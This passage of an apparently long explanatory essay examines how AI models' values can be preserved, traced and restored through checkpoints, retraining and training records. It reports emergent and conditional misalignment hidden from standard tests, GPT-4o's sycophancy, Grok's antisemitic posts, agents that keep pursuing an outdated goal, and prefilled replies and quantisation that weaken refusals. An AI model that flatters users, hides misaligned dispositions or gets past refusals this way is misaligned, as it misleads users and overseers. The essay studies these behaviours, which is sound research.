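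number = a × b, liking for cats = a.

The teacher starts at a = 1 and b = 1, so it writes the number 1. One step of training raises its liking for cats by moving a to 1.2, so it now writes 1.2. The student must learn to write 1.2 too. Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. If the student also starts at a = 1 and b = 1, the two weights affect the error equally, and a step of suitable size raises both to 1.1. The student then writes 1.21, and its liking for cats has risen from 1 to 1.1.

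Another student starts at a = −1 and b = −1. It also outputs 1 at first, because the minus signs cancel, and it gets the same training. But this training raises its output by making both weights more negative, so they move to −1.1.

| Starting weights | Number before and after | Liking for cats before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the teacher's | 1 → 1.21 | 1 → 1.1 |
| Different from the teacher's | 1 → 1.21 | −1 → −1.1 |

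The two students write the same numbers before and after the lesson, yet one comes to like cats more and the other less.

The general argument uses gradients, which list how strongly an output responds to each weight. Write N for the gradient of the number and C for the gradient of the liking for cats, both at the teacher's starting weights. N·C, the sum of their products weight by weight, measures how far the two outputs depend on the same weights. A small step of size ε towards liking cats changes the teacher's number by ε(N·C). When a student with the same starting weights takes a step of size η to copy that number, its liking for cats changes by

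η × ε × (N·C)².

A square is never negative, so the student cannot move away from the teacher's preference. If the student starts elsewhere, its own value of N·C replaces one of the two factors, and the product can be positive, negative or zero. In the example, ε is 0.2 and η is 0.5. N·C is 1 for the teacher and the first student and −1 for the other student, so the change is +0.1 for the first student and −0.1 for the other.

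This proof covers one very small step, and it allows the change to be zero even when the starting weights are the same. It explains how a preference can pass through unrelated data, but it does not predict how strong the effect will be after thousands of steps. It is therefore compatible with the failures that Nief and colleagues report.

Subliminal learning is a problem for anyone who relies on an archive of training data. In the auditing game, three teams found the hidden objective with the help of documents that described it. But someone who searched these 10,000 lists of numbers would find nothing about cats. To learn what the lists taught, they would need the starting checkpoint and the training settings so they could repeat the training. With a different starting checkpoint, the same lists might teach nothing, or something else.

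If the student's weights also survive, it is easier to recover its values by comparing its activations with those of the model it was trained from. Minder's agent used this difference to work out that the student had learned to love cats, without asking it any questions, even though the preference was not visible in the training data.

### Reloading a checkpoint or retraining the model

A developer who discovers an unwanted goal in a model can reload a checkpoint from before the goal appeared, as a company does when it rolls back a public chatbot. This restores the old weights exactly, and the old dispositions too if the deployment state is the same. But it discards everything useful the model has learned since, so the developer may prefer to train the current model until it behaves as it used to. If nobody kept the checkpoint, the developer has little choice but to do this or repeat the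 whole training run.

Retraining can restore the behaviour that the developer measures without restoring the rest. The toy teacher now has a = 1.2 and b = 1. Suppose its developer notices only that it writes 1.2 instead of 1. A corrective training step of the same size as before moves a to 1.1 and b to 0.88. The number it writes falls to about 0.97, close to the original, but its liking for cats is 1.1, only halfway back. Reloading the checkpoint would return both to exactly 1.

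Experiments on emergent misalignment show something similar in real models. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws that it didn't mention to the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced this at OpenAI with 6,000 examples of flawed code, then tried to reverse it. Training on only 120 examples of secure code lowered the misalignment score to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on the same number of examples of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%.

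On a wider set of tests, however, a longer run of retraining did not fully return some unwanted behaviours to their original levels. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from another subject mainly suppresses the general malice, while data from the same subject does more to undo the original training.

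Their comparison of activations before and after fine-tuning also detected changes that the behavioural test missed. In one series of models, they varied the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data. A feature associated with toxic characters became noticeably more active when the share was only 5%, while the misalignment score was still zero. A developer who has retrained a model could make the same comparison with the old checkpoint to check whether the model's internal activity, as well as its answers, has returned to what it was before.

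### What retraining leaves behind

Later researchers looked for dispositions that survive retraining. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After this, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they asked the same questions but told it to put the answer inside Python code, which resembled the insecure training data, misaligned answers became about ten times as common, though still rare at 0.41%. GPT-4o gave none before the fine-tuning.

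The effect was much stronger when the researchers mixed the two kinds of data instead of using one after the other. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of questions with the coding instruction and fewer than 0.4% without it. Mixing in harmless data hid the disposition from the standard test, just as it hid the subject of fine-tuning from Minder's method. The amnesic mice at MIT are a rough parallel, since they showed no fear in the box where they had received shocks but froze when light reactivated the right cells.

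An apparent cure can also depend on a superficial feature of the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign it, and a second round of risky advice had no effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. This is a reason to be cautious about Wang's 120 examples too, although that experiment used a different model and different data.

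Earlier training may also explain quick recoveries. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that a model which had learned to behave safely, then partly lost this through further training, relearned it faster than it had the first time. They saw the same pattern with emergent misalignment and with training a model to express a particular sentiment. So the earlier training must have left something in the weights that the model's behaviour no longer showed.

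If so, a small set of good examples may restore dispositions the model already had rather than teach it new ones. GPT-4o had extensive safety training before it was trained to write insecure code, and 120 examples could hardly have taught it to be harmless from scratch. Retraining might then fail on a model that kept weaker traces of its original dispositions. Bad training may also leave traces, so a retrained model could fall into bad behavior more easily than the checkpoint from before that training, even if both gave identical answers on every test.

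Developers who save checkpoints during fine-tuning can sometimes return to a version that learned the task but not an unwanted goal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 openly available models, and finds that models usually master the task before they become misaligned. In most cases, stopping earlier avoided the misalignment and kept more than 90% of the performance on the task. A developer who had saved only the first and last checkpoints could not return to that earlier point.

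## Two chatbot failures, one in the weights and one in the instructions

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, the model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, excessively flattering. OpenAI traced the problem to training, so restoring the old weights solved it. In July, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted praise for Hitler on the social network X. xAI traced this to a few lines of text that its software had added to Grok's instructions, and no archive of weights would have contained those lines.

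### A reward signal that favoured flattery

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. Late that night, to limit the harm quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

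The update had involved further training, in which OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals. This time it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

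Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company relied on the good results and released it.

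OpenAI could roll back the update with only the previous weights and the means to run them, without knowing why the new version flattered people. To explain the failure, it needed records of which changes it had combined, which reward signals it had used and how much each counted, as well as the test results and testers' reports. Investigators with both sets of weights could have measured how much more the new version flattered users, but they would not have found the thumbs-up ratings in either file. Even with its records, OpenAI wrote only that the changes "may have played a part". To confirm that they did, it would have to repeat the training without the suspect signal.

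Outsiders had much less evidence. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted GPT-4o's system prompt during the incident, compared it with the prompt used after the rollback, and found changes that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had rewritten the prompt as a temporary fix, so the two prompts could have differed even if training was the only cause.

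### Sixteen hours of outdated instructions

X users can ask Grok a question by tagging its account in a post. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI changed the software that prepares the account's input, and the change added outdated instructions to the prompt. The account then posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". The change was active for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes most of the company's explanation.

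xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". After experimenting with the instructions, it blamed three of them. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement above its "core values" and to echo extremist views that users had already expressed in the thread.

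An archive of the weights would have preserved Grok's disposition to post such things under those instructions. But an investigator who ran the weights without the instructions might have seen nothing wrong, and would not have known which lines to try. xAI could find those lines because it still had the text its software added.

The weights mattered too, even if they did not change that night. Before xAI gave its explanation, Ian Bicking argued that a small change to a system prompt could not push other companies' models into Nazism. The programmer Simon Willison includes the comment in *54 posts tagged "system-prompts"*. If Bicking is right, three lines were enough to change Grok's behaviour on 7 July because of how it had been trained.

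Outsiders could not check xAI's account properly. The company had been publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub since an incident in May, when Grok raised "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed that incident on a rogue employee (Gold, *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*). So in July people looked at the published prompts first and noticed that xAI had just deleted a line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". A CBS News commentary called the published instructions likely key factors.

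Solomon Messing of New York University doubted this. He told Engadget, in *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, that a change in training was more likely to be the cause than one line in a prompt, but that nobody could be sure without seeing the training data. If xAI's account is right, both guesses were wrong. xAI instead blamed the line about offending people, but Willison reports in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts, a collection its staff updated by hand.

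xAI promised to publish the new prompt, which would let people read the replacement but not confirm what the account had received on 8 July. Some of the evidence also fits the explanation poorly. The historian Angus Johnston called it "easily falsified", according to an article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reposted, and Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting from users. Echoing the thread would not account for those.

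Short-lived instructions are easy to lose. A company that saved its prompt at six every evening would have missed lines that were active from 11 p.m. until about 3 p.m. the next day. If it saved only the prompt file, it might have missed them at any hour, because other software added them. The safest record is the exact text that reached the model, with the time it was sent.

Few companies publish even the prompt file. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) examined eight developers and found that only Anthropic and xAI shared the system prompts of their leading chatbots. Anthropic's published versions left out the descriptions of the model's tools. The European Union's code of practice for AI asks companies that sign it to include the system prompt in a report on each model, but a single copy would not reveal a change that lasted 16 hours.

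### The parts of deployment state

By the companies' accounts, OpenAI's problem began with a change to the weights and xAI's with a change to the deployment state. When both have changed, a developer who kept the old and new versions of each can test all four combinations. If the failure appears with the new weights under both sets of instructions, training caused it. If it appears with the new instructions on both sets of weights, the instructions caused it. If it appears only when the new weights and new instructions are combined, neither change alone is enough to explain it. OpenAI could have used this test to check Pliny's suspicion about the prompt.

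Deployment state includes system instructions, the conversation so far, memory files, tools, the chat format, sampling settings and numerical precision. Instructions can state a goal. For example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a command that lets a user set a goal, which the agent pursues until it judges the goal complete or uses up its budget. Willison reports that the feature works mainly by inserting prewritten text at the end of each turn, so the particular goal is not in the weights. Willison also found in 2025 that GPT-5 could give the current date even when developers had not supplied it. OpenAI was apparently adding its own prompt, so a developer who saved every instruction they wrote would still have an incomplete record.

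A model's tools affect what information it gets, and therefore what it does. Soon after the July incident, xAI described two problems with its new model, Grok 4 (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it searched for the views of xAI or Musk to match them. With the same weights but no web search, Grok 4 could not have looked up either. Because the web changes, an investigator would need the search results as well as a list of the tools. xAI rewrote the instructions, published the changes, and said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works" (The Decoder, 2025). Like OpenAI's Sunday-night patch, the new prompt compensated for a tendency that was still in the weights.

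The chat format is the template that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Prefilling the reply, as some of the auditors did, can also make a model continue where it would otherwise have refused. Kaya (2026) tested this in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* on a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, which almost never complied with harmful requests when it began the reply itself. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, the model produced harmful content for 18.0% of the requests. Kaya also had to hold the date constant in the template of another model, Llama-3.2-3B, to keep the runs comparable.

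Sampling settings control how software picks each token from the scores that the model gives to the candidates. The main one is the temperature, T, and a token with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose a model must choose between refusing and complying, and refusing scores 2 points higher. The chance of complying is then

1 / (1 + exp(2/T)),

which is 12% at a temperature of 1 and 1.8% at 0.5. Over 20 separate choices of this kind, the chance that the model complies at least once is 92% at the higher temperature and 30% at the lower one. The model ranks refusal first in both cases, so its goals have arguably not changed, but the consequences could be very different. An investigator who reruns an incident once may also get the other answer.

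### Goals that arrive with the conversation

A conversation can shift a model's goal without anyone rewriting its instructions. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had AI agents manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agents to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to protect the environment instead. The researchers measured drift as

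drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget.

An agent with 80% of its budget in profitable stocks and 20% in green ones has a drift of 0.2. Over 30 rounds, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, while seven newer models or variants had about zero drift throughout.

The researchers then gave each newer model the history of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had the newer model continue the run for ten rounds. The system prompt still asked for profit. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal.

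In another test, each agent pursued profit for 15 rounds, then the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make lower emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did so when it could reason at length first. If someone had saved only the weights and final instructions of an agent that failed to switch, the record would have contained the emissions goal but not the profit goal the agent was still pursuing.

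Some of this drift may not be a change of goal. Some agents put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones, and GPT-5-mini did much better when told explicitly in the prompt that existing holdings were part of its budget. The effect also depended on the task. When the agents ranked emergency-room patients instead, most recovered after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) found that drift in long conversations levelled off and that reminders of the goal reduced it.

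Long-running agents often save notes in memory files and read them in later sessions. Much like the models that took over from GPT-4o-mini, a new agent that reads such a file starts from an earlier agent's account of what to do. An unwanted goal could therefore outlast the conversation in which it arose, and even the model itself. The takeover experiment used full histories, so it is only indirect evidence about short notes. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

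### Compressed copies that refuse different things

Numerical precision is partly a property of the weights, because rounding changes them, but operators often choose it when they deploy a model. Rounding can bring back forgotten text, and it might also change what a model refuses. Kaya tested the effect on refusals with three small chat models and copies of them that stored each weight in four bits, which allows only sixteen values.

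On 400 prompts designed to get around safety training, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% and its four-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it was not simply safer. Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction. After the eight supplied tokens, the original produced harmful content for 18.0% of requests and the four-bit copy for 24.2%. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change, and neither did any eight-bit copy after correction for the number of tests.

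Kaya then tested whether any changes to the weights as large as the rounding errors would have had these effects. Random changes of that size shifted the models in both directions, and the shifts averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding errors seemed to reverse the effect, though the evidence for this was weaker. The direction of the shift therefore depended on the particular errors. One common four-bit method, from the program llama.cpp, shifted neither Llama nor Qwen2.5-3B.

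A routine quality check might miss such a shift. When Kaya applied only half of Llama's rounding error, the model's ability to predict ordinary text barely changed, but its rate of compliance with the prompts fell by 5.8 percentage points. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports a similar problem with three-bit copies. Of the test items that had shown no bias, 6–21% began to show it, and standard quality measures did not detect the change.

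The mechanism behind refusal seems to survive rounding. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that rounding a model's weights preserved the direction in its activations that controls refusal, whereas removing some of the weights did not. But Kaya found that movement along this direction did not reliably predict whether a copy's behaviour would change. A copy can keep the mechanism and still decide borderline cases differently.

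Even the eight-bit copies, whose overall rates stayed about the same, gave replies that a judging model classified differently for 3–10% of requests. An investigator who wants to know why a system gave a particular answer therefore needs the exact copy that was running, or the full-precision checkpoint and a record of how to make the same compressed copy from it.

### If models learned while they worked

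A person's equivalents of these records are mostly in the brain. Following an instruction for a month probably changes synapses there, so a well-preserved brain would hold the instruction along with the person's character and memories of past conversations. The weights of today's chatbots normally stay fixed during use, so a checkpoint contains none of what happened afterwards. The contrast is incomplete, because the prescription of the Parkinson's patient who gambled also came from outside his brain.

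This separation makes a model's recent history easier to examine. xAI could remove one line of text, run the model again and compare the results, which nobody can do with an instruction a person remembers. But the separation also makes that history easier to lose, because a company may keep weights, prompts, conversations and search results in different places and delete them at different times. Storing conversations would also raise privacy problems that do not arise with weights.

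If models updated their weights during use, they would become more like brains in this respect. The checkpoint saved on release day would soon be out of date because it would lack what the model had since learned from its users. Copies serving different users would diverge, and each might need its own record. A readable instruction would become many small changes in the weights, which investigators would have to interpret by comparing checkpoints. Those changes would also be harder to undo. If Grok had learned from its own posts during those 16 hours, deleting the three lines might not have been enough, and xAI would have needed a checkpoint from before 11 p.m. on 7 July.

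## Rebuilding a model from its training record

A developer who has lost a model's weights but kept its training record could train the model again. The new model would probably have similar abilities and many of the same dispositions, but its weights and some of its answers would be different. The training record is more useful for finding out how a model came to have its goals, which the finished weights do not show.

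### What Ai2 released with Olmo 3

Most developers keep their training records private, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published almost everything for Olmo 3, a family of language models with 7 or 32 billion weights. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) call this the "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint and piece of data used to build the models.

The larger model first learned to predict 5.5 trillion tokens of text, including web pages, scientific papers and code. Two shorter stages improved its mathematics, coding and handling of long documents. Ai2 then turned it into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning.

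| What Ai2 released | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| The text used in each early stage | Search it for a topic, or retrain without some of it |
| The example answers, answer pairs and reinforcement-learning prompts | See what the model learned from at each later stage |
| Code and settings | Repeat a stage, or change one setting and compare |
| Checkpoints from during and after the stages | Find out when a behaviour appeared |
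| Training logs | Compare a new run with the original |

Researchers already use these checkpoints. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) used downloaded copies of the Olmo models from after each stage and recorded a hash for each, a short code that identifies the exact version.

In November 2026, Ai2 did the same for a suite of smaller models. *Introducing Olmicro* describes five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. The smallest model's first and longest stage of training takes about a day on one machine with eight graphics chips (GPUs), so a university could afford to repeat it with some of the data removed. But these are base models that haven't been trained as assistants, so Olmo 3 is still better for studying values.

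Anyone repeating Olmo 3's training would also need to know which choices its developers made along the way. For the 32-billion-weight model, they ran one stage twice with different random seeds and averaged the two sets of weights. They also fine-tuned with several settings and chose between the results partly through "vibe-tests", informal judgments of how each model behaved. Their taste may therefore have influenced the model's character without appearing in any dataset.

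### Tracing values to a stage of training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, studied when models acquire the opinions they express. They trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and saved checkpoints during training. They asked each checkpoint 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and found 92% agreement.

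The largest changes came early in supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. When they trained the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, its probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15 and its probability of giving a neutral answer hardly changed.

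The datasets differed in the same way. About 72% of the WildChat examples related to the 11 topics were neutral, while about 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Researchers mainly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political opinions.

Preference optimisation with two popular datasets changed the models' stances very little, because the better and worse answers differed mostly in style. The researchers then wrote their own pairs, with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it. When they marked the supportive answers as better, the DPO algorithm raised support for immigration by 0.53, while PPO, which penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, left it unchanged. An archive that kept the answer pairs but not the algorithm would therefore not show what the model had learned from them.

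A model's stance on immigration may reveal little about what it pursues when it acts, but *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports a similar pattern in behaviour. The team gave supervised fine-tuning, but no reinforcement learning, to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining, the first stage of training. The resulting models behaved much like the released ones on tests that included ethical dilemmas and opportunities to cheat at programming. The team warns that this may not hold for other model families.

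Olmo 3 seems to be an exception. The 32-billion-weight model scored 64.8 on Ai2's safety tests after supervised fine-tuning and 68.8 after 750 steps of reinforcement learning. Ai2 later continued that run to 2,300 steps, and the score rose to 83.6. A developer who kept records only from supervised fine-tuning would have missed most of this change.

A model's history may also affect how firmly it holds a preference. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States answer differently. They then tried to change the models' answers with an intervention called "override". Among models that leaned Republican after two stages of training, those that had already leaned Republican after the first stage changed 2% of their answers, while those that had been neutral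 changed 10%.

But the researchers counted a model as leaning Republican if fewer than 40% of its partisan answers matched the Democratic majority. The models that had leaned Republican throughout may have leaned further by the end, which would also make their answers harder to change.

### Tracing a behaviour to particular examples

Researchers who know which stage produced a behaviour may want to find the examples responsible, which is called training-data attribution. The most direct method is to train the model again without an example and see what changes, but this usually takes far too much computation. *LoRIF* (2026) used it to measure the effects of just 50 examples on GPT-2 small, a very small language model. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that were each missing one of the examples, which took 2,550 runs. It needed many seeds because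 chance differences between runs can hide the effect of a single example.

Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. As *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, they calculate how the weights, and therefore the model's answers, would change if one example counted slightly more or less. For a model trained on n examples, the effect of removing one is

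change in weights ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × g,

where g is the gradient of the model's error on that example and H describes how the gradient of the average error changes as the weights move.

Suppose a model has a single weight and learns the average of 1, 2 and 6, which is 3. If its error on each number is half the squared distance, then H is 1, and g for the number 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. The formula predicts that removing the 6 would lower the weight by 1, to 2. The average of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the formula gets the direction right but underestimates the drop. With a million examples, this particular error would be negligible.

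Language models introduce other errors. H has a row and a column for every weight, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training stopped where the average error was lowest, which is rarely true of a large network. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing examples or giving them more weight.

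*Under the Influence* (2026) points out that an example may also score highly for the wrong reason. An investigator who asks why a model flatters its users might find examples that merely share a cheerful tone with the flattering answer. Earlier tests on pretraining data did not check whether the high-scoring examples had the relevant property.

Values are probably harder to trace than facts. Only a few documents may mention an obscure date, but thousands of conversations could teach a model to be agreeable, and removing any one of them would change almost nothing. Google DeepMind's team reports in a follow-up post that removing fine-tuning examples that show an undesirable trait, such as negative emotion or confusion about the date, often fails to remove the trait from the model. One reason could be that other examples teach the trait without displaying it, just as one model picked up another's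 favourite animal from lists of numbers.

For now, investigators can use influence scores to choose which examples to test, but they need to retrain at least a small model to show that those examples caused the behaviour. They can retrain a model only if someone has kept the data, code and settings.

### Why a second run gives different weights

Before training starts, software fills the network with random numbers and shuffles the data. Both depend on random seeds, numbers that determine what a random-number generator produces. Repeating a run exactly requires the seeds and the order of the data, but even with both, rounding may make the new weights differ from the originals.

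Ai2 trained Olmo 3's base models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can store only even numbers between 256 and 512. In this format,

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

In the first sum, the computer can't represent 257, so it rounds back to 256 after adding each 1. In the second, it adds the two ones first, so they aren't lost to rounding. When many processors share a long sum, the order of the additions can depend on which processor finishes first and on the number and type of processors. Chips often add in a more precise format, which makes the errors smaller but doesn't eliminate them. Each difference affects the next training step, so two runs can drift apart over many thousands of steps.

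In *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), researchers saved the states of four random-number generators so they could resume training. But they had not forced the GPUs to use repeatable calculations, and they warned that a new run on another system might not produce identical weights.

Reinforcement learning is even harder to repeat, because the model generates some of its own training data. A tiny difference in the weights can change one word of an answer, which can change the rest of the answer and its score. During Olmo 3's training, some machines generated answers while others updated the weights. The machines generating answers switched to the new weights without stopping, so one version of the model could start an answer and the next version could finish it, depending on how fast the machines were running.

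Ettinger and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning of their smaller model with newer software. The rerun took about 6 days instead of 15, and the new model performed about as well as the first. This is encouraging for rebuilding a model's abilities, but it does not show that the two models would make the same choices.

### How much a model depends on chance

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, measured how much the seed matters. They took five small language models, with 14 to 410 million weights, and trained each one nine more times with the same text and settings but different seeds. The runs at each size reached similar accuracy, apart from two that had become unstable during training.

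Their individual answers varied much more. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 when two models always choose the same answer and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, κ was about 0.5 at the end of training. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%.

Larger models trained from different seeds may be more alike than smaller ones. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models with different seeds. The models first became more similar, then diverged sharply. The larger ones slowly converged again later in training, but the smallest never did.

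We can learn little about character from these experiments. The closest measure in *PolyPythias* was gender bias, which varied widely between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues think unreliable tests caused most of this variation.

There is more evidence from repeating only the fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports results from fine-tuning each model five times on the same data. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports moderate differences between seeds in how strongly models showed human-like errors of judgement, though averaging over three seeds gave a consistent pattern.

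*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes a larger model trained to answer in a particular style. The training seemed to make stereotyped answers more common with all three seeds, by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points, though only the first increase was clearly distinguishable from zero. The results suggest that repeating a recipe may reproduce the direction of a change more reliably than its size. Each of the three fine-tuning studies started all its repeats from the same base model, so rebuilding a model from the beginning could produce larger differences.

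A retrained model is more like a sibling with the same upbringing than the exact copy that reloading a checkpoint gives. Without the weights, a training record preserves a model's values only if every model the recipe might produce has the same V, in the notation used for brains. That may be true of a broad disposition, such as refusing to help build weapons, if thousands of examples teach it. It is much less likely to be true of the point at which a model gives in to a persistent user, or of a goal that emerged by chance in one run.

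### Checking that a training run produced a model

Investigators also need to know that a training record is genuine. A developer could leave out an embarrassing dataset, or hand over the record of a different model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) studies how a developer could prove to an outsider which data produced a set of weights.

Saved checkpoints let an outsider test whether a training record is accurate. Suppose a developer supplies the checkpoints from steps 10,000 and 11,000, with the data used in between. The outsider can load the first checkpoint, repeat the 1,000 steps and compare the result with the second. Rounding will prevent an exact match, so the outsider should repeat the interval several times to see how much the results vary. If the developer's checkpoint lies far outside that range, the record is probably wrong or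 incomplete.

Repeating every interval would take as much computation as the original training, so an outsider would have to choose a few at random. The runs in *PolyPythias* each have 143 intervals of 1,000 steps. Repeating ten of them would take about 7% of the original computation, but if the developer had tampered with only one interval, the outsider would miss it 93% of the time.

Choi and colleagues propose a test that takes less compute and could cover many more intervals, because it only runs the saved checkpoints and doesn't train them. Models temporarily fit their most recent training data unusually well, so a checkpoint should predict the latest examples better than later checkpoints do. If it doesn't, the developer may not have used those examples. The test is less suited to finding data that the developer used but left off the list, because the outsider doesn't have that text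 to test.

The researchers also describe a way for developers to commit to a random seed before training, so that they can't try many seeds and report only the one that gave a convenient result. In their experiments, the combined checks caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including every known attack on earlier methods.

Since then, fully open releases have given outsiders what they need to run such checks. Ai2 saved most of Olmicro's checkpoints every 1,000 steps and published the data and code, so anyone with enough computing power can resume training from one checkpoint and compare the result with the next. Companies that keep their data secret would have to let a trusted auditor do this privately.

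### How much space the record takes

The weights of a 32-billion-weight model take up little space compared with the rest of its training record. Each weight takes two bytes in bfloat16. To resume training properly, a developer also needs the optimiser state, which the training program uses to decide how far to move each weight. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps a running average of each weight's recent gradients and another of their squares. Training programs often also keep a more precise copy of each weight. At four bytes each, these three numbers add 12 bytes per weight.

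Olmo 3 divides text into tokens from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Two bytes can represent only 65,536 values, so the calculation below uses four bytes per token.

| Part of the record | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | 32 billion × 2 bytes | 64 gigabytes |
| Optimiser state | 32 billion × 12 bytes | 384 gigabytes |
| 100 checkpoints, weights only | 100 × 64 gigabytes | 6.4 terabytes |
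| 100 checkpoints with optimiser state | 100 × 448 gigabytes | 44.8 terabytes |
| Pretraining text | 5.5 trillion × 4 bytes | 22 terabytes |

The text and 100 complete checkpoints take up about 67 terabytes. They would fit on four 20-terabyte hard drives, though backups and decades of upkeep would add to the cost. Rebuilding the model would cost far more. Training and testing the original 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, which Ettinger and colleagues value at $2.75 million. Deleting the 64-gigabyte file to save space and relying on the recipe therefore makes little sense.

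### What the text leaves out of reinforcement learning

For the earlier stages of training, a record of the text and its order covers most of what the model learned from. In reinforcement learning, the model also learns from the scores its own answers receive, and a list of prompts contains neither the answers nor the scores.

Olmo 3's training program gave the model a prompt, collected several answers, and compared each answer's score with the group's average:

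advantage = score − average score of the group.

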